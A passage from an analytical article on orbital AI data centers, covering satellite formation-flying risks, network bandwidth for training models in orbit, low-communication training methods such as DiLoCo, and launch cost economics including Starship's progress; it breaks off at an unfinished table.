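If one satellite failed, the others would have to move out of its way, possibly before engineers knew what had gone wrong. Google mentions adding some side-to-side motion for "passive safety", so that a drifting satellite would pass beside its neighbors instead of hitting them. Google's flat 81-satellite example doesn't include this motion, and the paper doesn't simulate a failure.

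A collision between neighboring satellites would be slow, at about 10 to 20 cm/s. It could snap a solar panel or knock a laser out of line but would not shatter either satellite. *Assessing Collision Probability in Low-Thrust Deorbit* (2026) uses the usual threshold for a catastrophic collision, 40 kilojoules per kilogram of the object hit. Two satellites of equal mass would have to collide at about 280 m/s to reach it. A collision at 20 cm/s has about one two-millionth of that energy.

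Debris from outside the cluster is far more dangerous. At 10 km/s, a half-kilogram fragment would shatter a 575 kg satellite. NASA's formula, which the same paper uses, predicts that the breakup would produce about 600 pieces larger than 10 cm and 31,000 larger than 1 cm. If the pieces scattered evenly, two or three of those over 1 cm would hit a neighbor 100 m away with 10 square meters facing the blast. Many would cross the cluster within seconds, too fast for any satellite to dodge. Keeping the panels edge-on to the neighbors, as Google's flat cluster does, would make each satellite a smaller target.

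Operators can avoid debris they can track. If the whole cluster changes its forward speed by one centimeter per second, a day before a possible collision, it will be about 2.6 km from where it would have been. All the satellites have to do this together, because one that missed the maneuver would drift about 180 m relative to the others on every orbit.

*Coverage and Rate Analysis of Follower-Based LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) raises two further problems with large clusters. Clusters have to avoid one another wherever their orbits cross, and if the satellites in a cluster take instructions from a single leader, the leader's failure can disable them all. Google could avoid the second problem by letting any satellite take over the planning.

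### Evidence from real formations

Pairs of satellites have already flown this close. Germany's radar satellites TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X began flying a few hundred meters apart in 2010, at an altitude of a little over 500 km, and continued for years. Their paths wind around each other, offset sideways and vertically, so drifting forward or backward doesn't bring them together. This is the best evidence that two satellites can safely fly as close as Google wants, though these two didn't also have to maintain a high-bandwidth laser link.

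The European Space Agency's Proba-3 mission has achieved much greater precision. One of its two spacecraft blocks the Sun so the other can photograph the Sun's outer atmosphere. ESA's *Proba-3 achieves precise formation flying* (2025) reports that the spacecraft held their relative position to within a millimeter or so for several hours, without help from the ground. A camera on one spacecraft tracks flashing lights on the other. They normally fly about 150 m apart, and in November 2025 they approached to 30 m, according to Sener, the Spanish company that leads the mission's industrial team.

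Proba-3, however, flies in a very different orbit, which takes it more than 60,000 km from the Earth, according to Sener's *Proba-3 Mission Carries Out Its First Autonomous Formation Flying Operations in Orbit*. At that distance there is no noticeable drag, and the differences in gravity that push neighboring satellites apart are more than 800 times weaker than at 650 km. The mission is therefore good evidence that the sensors and automatic control work, but weak evidence of how hard it is to hold a formation in low orbit.

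Proba-3 has also shown how a formation can lose a member. In mid-February 2026, a fault made one spacecraft slowly turn its solar panel away from the Sun, according to ESA's *Work ongoing to restore contact with Proba-3's Coronagraph* (2026). The spacecraft failed to enter its emergency safe mode, its battery ran down and it stopped transmitting. ESA's *Proba-3’s Coronagraph is alive!* (2026) announced on March 19 that controllers had regained contact after more than a month. ESA (2026) reported that the pair flew in formation again on June 4 and that the camera was undamaged.

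In the Proba-3 mission, only one other spacecraft had to keep its distance. In Google's cluster, a satellite that went silent for a month would have dozens of neighbors. If 1% of satellites lost control each year, an 81-satellite cluster would have about four such failures in five years. Google would need a reliable way for the other satellites to move out of the way without waiting for instructions from the ground.

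### What two satellites can test

The two satellites planned for 2027 should give Google its first measurements of a fast laser link in orbit, under vibration, temperature changes and relative motion. The most useful results would be the data rate, how often the link drops, and how quickly the telescopes realign afterward. Google could also compare the satellites' fuel use with its predictions.

Google does not seem to have announced how far apart the satellites will fly or in what pattern, and both determine how much the flight can show about formation flying. Planet says that the satellites will fly "in tandem". If one follows the other along the same orbit, they can keep a steady distance without tracing an ellipse, so the flight would not test the elliptical motion the cluster depends on. A single 9.6 Tbps beam should also work over 100 km or more, so a successful link at that distance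 would be little evidence that satellites can fly 200 m apart.

Two satellites have only one distance between them to control, even if they fly close together, while a cluster of 81 has 3,240. A test with two satellites can't show whether software can steer a whole cluster around a failed member, or whether one satellite can keep lasers on several neighbors at once. Google could rehearse part of this by simulating a failure in one satellite while the other moves away. It could also simulate the other 79 satellites on the ground and make the real pair respond to them.

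## Can a cluster of satellites train large AI models?

Flying satellites a few hundred meters apart makes sense mainly for training. A satellite with a full rack of chips, like SpaceX's AI1, can often run a trained model by itself, but training a leading model takes hundreds of thousands of chips that must keep synchronizing one set of parameters.

### Why training needs a fast network

In the most common arrangement, each rack holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the training text, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). At each step, a rack calculates a gradient, a list showing how to adjust every parameter to reduce the model's error on those tokens. All the racks then average their gradients, which is called all-reduce, and make the same adjustment before starting the next step. Without the averaging, the copies would become different models.

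Every rack has to wait for the average, so a slow network leaves all the chips idle. Van Berkel cites a calculation by the Belgian research institute imec in which communication takes 20% to 50% of GPT-3's training time on the ground, depending on the chip generation.

Unlike training, inference does not require copies of a model to exchange data. Van Berkel estimates that a handful of racks could run eight copies of a trillion-parameter model.

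### Eight thousand racks against eight thousand satellites

In July 2026, van Berkel compared training a trillion-parameter model in a one-gigawatt data center with training it on 8,000 satellites of 100 kW each. The data center had 8,000 racks using 120 kW each, and he assumed each satellite had the same computing power as a rack.

His comparison depends on bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of a network can send data to the other half. Racks on the ground connect through a Clos network, several layers of switches that give them a huge number of parallel paths. Van Berkel's satellites instead pass data from neighbor to neighbor. He considers a flat grid of 89 by 90 satellites, where each has four neighbors, and a cube of 20 by 20 by 20, where each has six. Extra links join opposite sides, so the outermost satellites have as many neighbors as the rest.

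A cut through the middle of the cube crosses only 800 links, including those that join opposite faces. If each link runs at 100 Gbps, the speed of Starlink's lasers, together they carry 10 terabytes per second (TB/s). The flat grid has about 180 links across its middle, which carry 2.25 TB/s at the same speed per link. Van Berkel puts the ground network at 28,800 TB/s.

The effect on training depends on how much computing the chips do for each byte they exchange. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token. Averaging moves about 12 bytes per parameter at each step, however many tokens the step covers. Therefore:

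operations per byte = 6 × tokens per step / 12

With a million tokens per step, this comes to 500,000 operations per byte. The ground data center trains at about 2,000 exaFLOP/s (one exaFLOP/s is a billion billion operations per second). That requires 4,000 TB/s of bandwidth, and the data center has seven times as much. The cube's 10 TB/s would support only 5 exaFLOP/s, so training would run 400 times slower.

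Van Berkel estimates that training in orbit would increase costs more than a hundredfold, though he calls this a rough indication. He concludes that training leading models cost-effectively in orbit is not credible within two to three years, and that even ten years looks optimistic.

### The same comparison with Google's links

These figures assume Starlink-type lasers, whereas Google proposes links of about 10 Tbps, a hundred times as fast. Van Berkel plots the faster links on one of his charts, but his main figures leave them out. They change the result a great deal:

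| Network | Speed of each link | Data rate between halves | Training speed | Times slower than the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | 800 Gbps | 28,800 TB/s | 2,000 exaFLOP/s | – |
| Cube | 100 Gbps | 10 TB/s | 5 exaFLOP/s | 400 |
| Flat grid | 100 Gbps | 2.25 TB/s | 1.1 exaFLOP/s | 1,800 |
| Cube | 10 Tbps | 1,000 TB/s | 500 exaFLOP/s | 4 |
| Flat grid | 10 Tbps | 225 TB/s | 110 exaFLOP/s | 18 |

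The last two rows are still too favorable to orbit. Van Berkel points out that the usual ways of averaging over such a grid send the data across the middle once per dimension. That would make the cube 12 times slower than the ground and the flat grid 36 times slower.

Delays add to this. Van Berkel assumes a delay of 20 microseconds per link, so a message takes up to 0.6 milliseconds to cross the cube and up to 1.8 milliseconds to cross the flat grid. By comparison, a training step of a million tokens would take only 3 milliseconds at full speed. Light covers 200 m in less than a microsecond, so nearly all of the assumed delay must come from the equipment, and faster switching could reduce it.

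The number of tokens per step matters even more. A million is low for a machine of this size. Meta used up to 16 million for its largest Llama 3 model. At 16 million, the chips do 16 times as much computing for each byte, so full speed requires only 250 TB/s, or 750 TB/s with three crossings. The cube with Google's links has 1,000 TB/s, which is enough. The flat grid would be about 2.2 times slower than the ground, and delays would hardly matter because each step would last about 48 milliseconds. Operators can't keep increasing the step size, because larger steps eventually make training less efficient. But bandwidth alone doesn't rule out training in orbit if Google's links work as planned. With 100 Gbps links, even the cube would be 75 times slower than the ground.

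The cube is also harder to fly because its satellites can shade one another. In Pénot and Balakrishnan's three-dimensional cluster, this happens when satellites are more than 6 m across. Van Berkel estimates that a 100 kW satellite needs about 250 square meters of solar panels, or a square about 16 m wide. A flat cluster avoids most of the shading but has fewer links across its middle.

### Satellites that act as switches

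A cluster could copy the ground network more closely by using some satellites only to pass data along. Pénot and Balakrishnan find that simple grids scale badly because paths grow longer and links near the center become congested. They propose a Clos network in which the share of satellites left for computing is

k / (k + 4L − 6)

where k is the number of lasers on each switching satellite and L is the number of layers in the network, counting the computing satellites as one.

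With 12 lasers per switch, the most they tested, about 7,800 computing satellites would need six layers and nearly 11,700 switches. With 40 lasers per switch, 8,000 computing satellites would need four layers and only 2,000 switches. Each computing satellite would have two links. At 10 Tbps per link, the two halves of this 40-laser network could exchange 10,000 TB/s, 2.5 times what van Berkel's training run needs with a million tokens per step.

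Pénot and Balakrishnan found arrangements with unblocked laser paths for clusters up to 2 km in radius, so the geometry seems workable for a couple of thousand satellites. They did not test whether one satellite could keep 40 lasers on target at once.

Van Berkel suggests a different layout, with the computing satellites in one plane and the switches in a parallel one, but he doesn't work out the orbits. Two planes flying side by side would pass through each other twice per orbit, so they would have to be tilted, with one behind the other, as in Pénot and Balakrishnan's three-dimensional cluster.

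He also finds that larger satellites could make the problem worse. If each had eight times the computing power, the cube would shrink to 10 satellites along each edge and have a quarter as many links across its middle. Each satellite would then need four times as many lasers in every direction to keep the same bandwidth.

### Training with fewer exchanges

Chips can train a model together without averaging their gradients at every step. In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which divides the chips into groups. Each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps, often 100 or more. The groups then average their parameter changes and use the result to update a shared model, from which they all continue.

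Waiting longer between exchanges reduces the data sent but usually lowers the model's quality. The copies drift further apart, so their average becomes less useful for the next adjustment, as *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured this by training a language model on two machines. They exchanged 94 gigabytes in total when they synchronized every 128 steps and 23.6 gigabytes when they synchronized every 512. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 34.13 with averaging at every step, 35.35 with synchronization every 128 steps, and 36.37 with synchronization every 512.

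Google's newer version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), also tolerates failures. It divides the model's parameters into 24 fragments and exchanges one at each step while the chips keep working. A central program called the syncer merges the copies that arrive in time and continues without any group of chips that has failed.

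*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) calculates that conventional training of a 5-billion-parameter model across eight sites would need 198 Gbps to keep the chips busy 95% of the time. The paper's method would need 3.3 Gbps, or 0.84 Gbps with compression. In real training runs with eight groups, a 9-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 68.0 on text tests and 55.3 on image tests, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for conventional training. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbps. This was more than 20 times faster than conventional averaging, which few engineers would try over links that slow.

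The data exchanged grows with the number of parameters. For a trillion-parameter model with steps of the same length, the compressed method would need about 170 Gbps, and conventional training about 40 Tbps. Laser links between satellites already reach 400 Gbps, according to *Revolutionizing Wireless Communications with Space Data Centers* (2026), so current technology could probably connect the groups.

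The method does not reduce the traffic inside each group. In Google's tests, every group was an ordinary training cluster that averaged its gradients at every step. Splitting van Berkel's cube into eight smaller cubes could slow training, because each would still have to average gradients for a trillion parameters with only a quarter as many links across its middle.

Fast links would be unnecessary if each group were a single satellite, but a large training run would then have hundreds or thousands of groups, and Google tested only up to 16. Sixteen satellites with 120 kW each would use about 2 megawatts, whereas leading training runs use tens of megawatts. Quality had also begun to fall at 16 groups. A 2-billion-parameter model scored 33.6 on image tests, compared with 38.2 for conventional training, although its text score fell by less than a point.

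Part of the problem is that each copy trains on fewer tokens per step as the number of groups grows, according to *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026). Douillard, Rush and colleagues expect larger models and more training data to reduce the loss. This is plausible, since *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites research in which DiLoCo's results improved with model size. However, going from 16 groups to thousands would be a big step.

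Van Berkel sees no obvious alternative to all-reduce, but researchers are testing some. In *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026), each worker exchanges data with only one or two randomly chosen others. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), chips were busy 92% to 96% of the time with 500 steps between exchanges, compared with 74% to 85% for ordinary DiLoCo. These experiments used models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, hundreds of times smaller than van Berkel's. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a similar system for models of more than 100 billion parameters.

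Tolerance of failures may be as useful in orbit as the lower data rate. If each of the 8,000 satellites carried 72 chips, and the chips had memory errors as often as Google's beam test suggests, radiation would interrupt training about 2 million times a year. In Google's simulations of 1.2 million and 2.4 million interruptions a year, eight groups of chips did useful work 80% to 88% of the time, compared with 40% to 58% for a single group that could continue without its failed chips. Douillard's summary shows a wider gap, 88% against 27%, because its baseline is a conventional system that can't continue without failed chips.

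Silent errors would remain a danger because the syncer could merge a corrupted copy into the shared model. The syncer also runs on ordinary processors, which Google chose for their reliability on the ground. In the beam test, these processors crashed far more often than the TPUs, so a syncer in orbit might need a backup.

### Inference across several satellites

An operator may still want to split inference between satellites to use the chips more efficiently. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues, 2026) examines two ways of doing this with links of up to 800 Gbps.

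In one arrangement, one satellite processes the prompt and another generates the answer. The first sends its intermediate results to the second once per request, about 12.6 gigabytes for a prompt of 32,000 tokens. Depending on the prompt's length, this transfer accounts for 24% to 31% of the wait for the first token at 100 Gbps, but only about 4% to 6% at 800 Gbps. A distance of 1,000 km between the satellites adds only 3 milliseconds.

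The other method divides the work within each layer of the model. Data then has to travel to the second satellite and back at every layer for every token. With 94 layers and satellites 100 km apart, the travel time of light alone would limit the answer to 16 tokens per second. To write 100 tokens per second with little delay, the satellites have to be within about 1 to 3 km of each other. Google's close formation could therefore be useful for inference even if Google never trained a model in orbit.

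Inference also needs less switching equipment than training. Bargatin and colleagues allow one routing unit for about every 100 computing units on their tethered chain, while the Clos network with 40 lasers per switch needs one switch for every four computing satellites.

### Which work each side defends

SpaceX has chosen the easier case, inference on single satellites. According to Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer*, its first AI1 satellite will carry a version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips, and should launch in late 2027. Van Berkel rejects training in orbit but considers this kind of inference promising, so his network figures are not much of an objection to SpaceX's initial plan.

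Starcloud's 2024 white paper, "Why we should train AI in space", defends training in orbit most directly. Van Berkel's figures don't apply to Starcloud's proposed single large structure, where cables would connect the chips.

*AI Infrastructure in Space* argues for keeping training on the ground in the near term, on the expectation that satellites will exchange data only when their orbits bring them within range of each other. This objection is strong for scattered satellites but weaker for Google's design, because each satellite in it keeps the same neighbors.

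Google has not given up on training. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use their radiation tests to defend only inference, but they propose 10 Tbps links because large-scale training needs them. Douillard, Rush and colleagues cite the Suncatcher paper for an example of a setting where bandwidth is scarce and hardware is unreliable, and they expect methods like their Decoupled DiLoCo to become necessary in such settings. Google could use fast lasers within each cluster and Decoupled DiLoCo between clusters, but it has not yet tested either in orbit.

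## Can launch become cheap enough?

At Falcon 9's list price, launching a gigawatt of SpaceX's AI1 satellites would cost about $46 billion, slightly more than a gigawatt data center on the ground, including its chips. Google and SpaceX both hope launch costs will fall to about $200 per kilogram or less.

Estimates of today's launch price differ by more than a factor of two. The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* gives $2,700 to $3,000 per kilogram for a Falcon 9. Turyshev calculates about $3,360 from the list price. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use $3,600 for a Falcon 9 that carries less cargo because it must save fuel to land its first stage. Forethought's figure of roughly $1,500 probably refers to the larger Falcon Heavy, which Google's researchers put at about $1,800 when it was new.

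### Launched power price

Google compares launch with electricity using a measure it calls the launched power price:

launched power price = (satellite mass × launch price) / (solar power × years of life)

A Starlink v2 mini weighs 575 kg, so launching it at $3,600 per kilogram costs about $2.1 million. Spread over 28 kW and five years, that comes to about $14,700 per kilowatt per year. At $200 per kilogram, the launch cost would be about $810 per kilowatt per year.

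| Satellite | Mass | Solar power | Life | Price at $3,600 per kg | Price at $200 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink v2 mini | 575 kg | 28 kW | 5 years | $14,700 | $810 |
| Starlink v1 | 260 kg | 7 kW | 5 years | $26,600 | $1,470 |
| Iridium | 860 kg | 2 kW | 12.5 years | $124,600 | $6,900 |
| OneWeb | 150 kg | 0.8 kW | 5 years | $135,800 | $7,500 |

Iridium's satellites weigh more than twice as much per kilowatt as OneWeb's, but they last two and a half times as long, so their launched power price is slightly lower. Both companies designed their satellites for communication, which doesn't take much power, so their figures are a poor guide to a satellite full of AI chips.

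The Starlink figure is also uncertain, because SpaceX has not published the satellite's exact power. Google's team started from outside estimates of the panel area, about 105 square meters, and assumed the cells were 22% efficient. If they are 30% efficient, as van Berkel assumes, the satellite would produce about 39 kW, and its launched power price at $200 per kilogram would drop to about $600. The newer Starlink V3 weighs about 2,000 kg and has 250 square meters of panels, according to van Berkel. With Google's assumptions about the cells, its launched power price would be about $1,190, so SpaceX's satellites are not necessarily getting lighter per kilowatt.

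Google estimates that electricity on the ground costs $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year, including the extra 9% to 40% that cooling and other equipment use. At $200 per kilogram, launching a Starlink v2 mini costs roughly as much per kilowatt per year as electricity at the average price in Epoch AI's model, $830. The launch price would have to fall to about $140 per kilogram to match the cheapest sites on the ground, but could be as high as $740 and still match the most expensive.

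### What the comparison leaves out

The price of electricity on the ground includes the cost of building power plants, but the launched power price covers only the cost of carrying one to orbit. Comparing the two therefore leaves out the cost of building the satellite. At 40 kg per kilowatt, Turyshev's typical figure, every $100 per kilogram spent on building the satellite adds $800 per kilowatt per year, about the price of the electricity it replaces.

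The comparison also uses two different measures of power. Google divides the Starlink's mass by the output of its solar panels, whereas the ground figure is per kilowatt that reaches the computers. In Turyshev's one-megawatt example, the panels have to produce about 1.7 megawatts when new. The satellite's other equipment adds 25% to the load, converting and distributing the power loses 8%, and the panels lose 15% of their output over the mission. Short periods of shadow account for the rest. Applying the same ratio to the Starlink raises its figure from $810 to about $1,370.

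That correction raises the Starlink's mass from about 20 to 34 kg per kilowatt, the bottom of Turyshev's range for an orbital data center. At his typical value of 40 kg per kilowatt and a launch price of $200 per kilogram, the launched power price is $1,600, nearly twice both Google's figure and the average electricity bill. If SpaceX's AI1 meets its target of 14.3 kg per kilowatt, its launched power price would be about $570.

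Timing makes a smaller difference. An operator pays for launch years before it has used all the power, and investors expect a return on that money. At the yearly rate Epoch AI uses for servers in its model, that return would raise the $810 to about $970.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues state that they did not intend a "comprehensive economic feasibility study". They leave out the cost of chips because a data center needs them in either place, and the cost of buildings because it is separate from the cost of power. Leaving out chips is reasonable, but a satellite's solar panels are its power supply, so a comparison of power costs should include the cost of making them. The calculation does support the narrower conclusion that, at $200 per kilogram, launch costs alone would no longer rule out computing in orbit.

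### A ceiling for launch and construction together

Turyshev compares the whole satellite, apart from its chips, with everything it would replace on the ground. Orbit can compete only if

(L + B) × m + C_link + C_ops ≤ C_terr

L is the price of launching a kilogram, B is the cost of building a kilogram of satellite, and m is the mass per kilowatt delivered to the chips. Per kilowatt, C_link is the cost of communicating with the ground, C_ops is the cost of running the system, and C_terr is the cost of a ground data center without its computing hardware.

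Turyshev puts the ground cost at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. To match that at 40 kg per kilowatt, launch and construction together can cost at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram, before communication and operations. Falcon 9's list price for launch alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that limit. Each $1,000 per kilowatt spent on communication or operations lowers the limit by $25 per kilogram.

Epoch AI's estimate of $14 billion per gigawatt is near the low end of Turyshev's range and gives a ceiling of $350 per kilogram. That ceiling does not account for the electricity that orbit saves or for the shorter life of a satellite compared with a building. In Epoch AI's model, everything except the computing hardware costs $2.4 billion a year, including electricity. That amount would pay for about $10 billion of equipment that lasts as long as servers do, which gives a ceiling of about $250 per kilogram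 at Turyshev's mass and $700 at AI1's.

If launch costs $200 per kilogram, an operator has $50 per kilogram left to build the heavier satellite and $500 per kilogram to build AI1. Satellites have traditionally cost thousands of dollars per kilogram, while a 1.5-ton car priced at $30,000 costs $20 per kilogram. Building a satellite for $50 per kilogram seems out of reach, but mass production might bring the cost down to $500. SpaceX's target for satellite weight therefore matters at least as much to its case as the launch price.

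### Estimates for a complete data center

In May 2026 Forethought estimated the cost of a gigawatt of computing over five years, including $25.6 billion of computing hardware in every case:

| Scenario | Launch price per kg | Total | Without computing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | – | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Ground, own solar panels and gas | – | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
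| Ground, off the grid with full battery backup | – | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Orbit, conservative | $250 | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, median | $100 | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Orbit, optimistic | $50 | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

In the median case, an orbital data center saves 7% compared with one on the grid. Forethought's estimate therefore suggests that orbital data centers would need a launch price well below the $200 per kilogram that Google discusses. Forethought also finds that solar power in orbit could match the cost of off-grid solar power on the ground at a launch price of about $250 per kilogram, but that comparison covers only the power supply.

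The orbital scenarios change server weight as well as launch price, assuming servers 17% lighter than those on the ground in the median case and 54% lighter in the optimistic case. Forethought's result also seems to depend on very cheap satellites as well as cheap launch. One of its growth scenarios has 1,095 Starship flights putting about 4 gigawatts into orbit, which at 150 tons a flight is about 41 kg per kilowatt. If satellites in the median case weigh about the same, launching a gigawatt costs $4 billion to $6 billion, depending on the number of spares. That leaves roughly $4 billion to $5 billion for building the satellites, or around $100 per kilogram.

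Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* compares launch and chip costs for a cluster of 1,000 Nvidia H100s that would weigh about 16 tons. A dedicated Falcon 9 would cost $74,000 per chip, about twice the price of the chip itself. At $100 per kilogram, launch would cost $1,600 per chip, or around 5% of the chip's price. The Falcon 9 figure is slightly high because the rocket could carry several more tons for the same price.

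### The learning curve

Google's forecast of $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s rests partly on SpaceX's past prices. When the company's first rocket, Falcon 1, reached orbit, launching a kilogram cost at least $30,000 in today's money. By the time SpaceX introduced Falcon Heavy, the price had fallen to about $1,800, and the company had launched around 400 tons in total. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues fit a learning rate of about 20% to this history, meaning the price fell by about a fifth each time the total mass launched doubled.

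If that continues, the price after any number of doublings is

price = $1,800 × 0.8^(doublings since 400 tons)

For the price to fall from $1,800 to $200 per kilogram, the total mass SpaceX has launched would have to double about 9.85 times. The total would then be around 920 times the original 400 tons, or about 370,000 tons. A Starship that carries 200 tons would need some 1,800 flights to launch that much, or 180 a year for ten years.

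Small changes in the assumptions have a large effect. Google's team got learning rates between about 18% and 24%, depending on which prices and rockets it included:

| Learning rate | Mass to launch | Flights a year at 200 tons each | Flights a year at 100 tons each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 860,000 tons | 430 | 860 |
| 20% | 370,000 tons | 180 | 370 |
| 24% | 100,000 tons | 50 | 100 |

The last column uses the capacity SpaceX gives for the current Starship. Google calculates that, with a 20% learning rate, launching 104,000 tons would bring the price to about $300. A Starlink v2 mini's launched power price would then be about $1,200, still within the range of electricity costs on the ground.

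The choice of starting point matters more than the learning rate. Between Falcon Heavy's first flight in 2018 and March 2026, SpaceX's cumulative launched mass doubled 4.2 times, to about 7,400 tons. If the price had fallen 20% with each doubling, it would have reached about $700 per kilogram. Forethought's figure for 2026 is about $1,500, and a Falcon 9 costs about twice that. If the curve instead starts from $1,500 and 7,400 tons, SpaceX would have to launch almost 4 million tons to reach $200, which would take more than 19,000 flights even at 200 tons each.

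SpaceX's prices have mostly fallen in jumps when it introduced a new rocket, as Google notes in its paper. Google defends its starting point by arguing that the price of a new rocket is probably tied to real costs. Later prices also depend on competition, and SpaceX has had little. This is plausible, and SpaceX's costs may well have kept falling after 2018 while its prices did not. But in that case the curve is a better guide to what SpaceX could afford to charge than to what customers will pay. Google likewise describes its analysis as an assessment of what the economics could support, not a prediction of the price.

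The paper also cites solar panels, whose price has followed a learning rate of about 20% for more than 40 years. But many manufacturers compete to sell panels, so they have had to pass on most of their savings to buyers.

Google's forecast also requires 370,000 tons of cargo. SpaceX wants 100,000 Starlink V3 satellites, which at 2,000 kg each would weigh 200,000 tons, more than half of that total. Google's team still thinks launches are unlikely to grow enough without large satellite networks from other companies, and suggests that orbital computing could provide the demand. At Turyshev's mass per kilowatt, 370,000 tons would be about 9 gigawatts of computing. But the early satellites would have to launch before prices had fallen far enough, so they would cost more than data centers on the ground.

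### What reuse could save

Google's other method adds up what a Starship flight should cost SpaceX instead of relying on past prices. The estimate uses the planned fourth version, which would carry 200 tons. If SpaceX threw away the rocket every time, a launch would cost about $460 per kilogram. Using every part ten times would cut that to about $60, and using it 100 times to about $15. Fuel alone costs about $8 per kilogram, so reuse could not bring the cost below that.

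Forethought made a similar estimate with a $90 million rocket, of which the booster, or first stage, accounts for $60 million. It adds up to $5 million per flight for fuel, staff and refurbishment. Its own figures mostly assume 150 tons of cargo, but recalculating them for other payloads shows how closely the two estimates agree:

| Uses of each stage | Cost per flight (Forethought) | Per kg at 100 tons | Per kg at 150 tons | Per kg at 200 tons | Google's estimate |
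|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $95 million | $950 | $633 | $475 | $460 |
| 10 | $14 million | $140 | $93 | $70 | $60 |
| 25 | $7.6 million | $76 | $51 | $38 | – |
| 100 | $2.9 million | $29 | $19 | $15 | $15 |

Most of the saving from reusing a rocket comes in its first ten flights. Going from 10 flights to 100 saves at most another $111 per kilogram, so orbital computing does not need SpaceX's target of 100 flights per rocket. Reusing the upper stage matters a great deal, though, because each flight would otherwise use up a $30 million stage. Forethought estimates that if SpaceX reused only the booster, launch would cost about $228 per kilogram with 180 tons of cargo.

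Refurbishment is the least certain part of the launch cost. Google assumes it costs about 1% of the rocket's value per flight, based on the Falcon 9, whose upper stage is not recovered. Starship's upper stage returns from orbit, and its heat shield has to survive more than 1,400 °C. Forethought quotes Musk as calling a reusable heat shield the "biggest remaining problem". Google's team also calculated the launch cost with refurbishment at 15% and got $38 per kilogram with 100 uses. Fifteen percent of a $90 million rocket would be $13.5 million, or $68 per kilogram for refurbishment alone, so the team seems to have applied the percentage to only part of the rocket. Even $68 would leave $132 per kilogram for other costs before the total reached $200.

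Neither estimate seems to include the cost of developing Starship, which The Next Web puts at more than $15 billion. Spread over Google's 370,000 tons, that cost would add about $40 per kilogram, but over 50,000 tons it would add $300. SpaceX can therefore recover the money at a low price only if Starship flies very often.

### Where Starship stands

Starship had flown 15 times by mid-November 2026, including four times that year. The thirteenth flight was due to release the first Starlink V3 satellites on a suborbital path (Spaceflight Now, *SpaceX to deploy first Starlink V3 satellites on suborbital Starship-Super Heavy flight*, 2026). On the first orbital flight, in September, one of the booster's 33 engines and one of the upper stage's six shut down early, and SpaceX shortened the mission (Boyle, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*, 2026).

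Starship's fifteenth flight took off on November 13 and stayed up for about 22 and a half hours before the launch tower caught the upper stage, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). SpaceX had hoped to catch both stages, but Wall (2026) reports in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* that the booster came down in the Gulf of Mexico after a low-fuel alarm.

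SpaceX has less experience reusing Starship. Dinner (2026) reports in *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* that the company has recovered three boosters, all of the first version, and reused two of them. It has not recovered a booster of the current third version or flown any upper stage twice. Wall notes that SpaceX has not yet shown that it can quickly prepare either stage for another flight. Starship is therefore still close to the top row of the cost table.

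The rocket has also carried less than its advertised payload. Each of the two orbital flights released 26 Starlink V3 satellites, which together weigh 52 tons at van Berkel's figure of 2,000 kg each. That is about half of the 100 tons SpaceX gives for the current version. If a rocket used once costs $95 million, Forethought's figure, the September flight cost about $1,800 per kilogram, the same as Falcon Heavy's original price. These were test flights, so SpaceX may have chosen to carry less than the rocket could lift.

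Falcon 9 is the best evidence that SpaceX can improve quickly. Its boosters typically fly about 15 times, according to Forethought, and one has been reflown 34 times, according to *spacex s1 analysis*, an investor's reading of the company's stock-market filing. Falcon's yearly flights grew from about 25 in 2020 to 165 in 2025, or 46% a year. If Starship's yearly flights grew at that rate from four in 2026, it would fly about 370 times by the end of 2035. With 200 tons on every flight, Google's learning curve would then put the price at about $330 per kilogram.

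Reaching a total of 1,800 flights by 2035 would take growth of about 80% a year, with almost 800 flights in the final year. That is ambitious, but Wall reports that SpaceX has a far higher goal of 10,000 flights a year by 2030. Forethought's "slow" scenario is also faster than Google's. The label is hard to justify, since the scenario has Starship making 1,095 flights in 2031, six times Google's average rate.

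Forethought nevertheless expects orbital data centers to become competitive within three to five years if Starship stays on schedule, though it doubts they will supply a meaningful share of computing before 2030. SpaceX had not yet put a Starship into orbit or caught an upper stage when Forethought published that forecast. It has since done both, so the forecast looks somewhat stronger. The important evidence will be how much work the caught upper stage needs before it can fly again.

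### What SpaceX pays and what it charges

All the estimates based on reuse give SpaceX's own cost. According to New Space Economy, Musk's claims for Starship also refer to what SpaceX would spend and are not confirmed prices for customers. Prices can be much higher than costs. SpaceX reuses its Falcon 9 boosters dozens of times, yet customers still pay around $3,000 per kilogram. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite estimates that SpaceX keeps as much as 75% of the price as profit. At that margin, a launch that costs SpaceX $60 per kilogram would cost a customer $240 per kilogram.

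The margin determines how often SpaceX has to reuse each rocket before Google can buy a launch at $200 per kilogram. The table assumes a $90 million rocket and $5 million in other costs per flight:

| SpaceX's margin | Uses needed at 100 tons per flight | Uses needed at 200 tons per flight |
|---|---|---|
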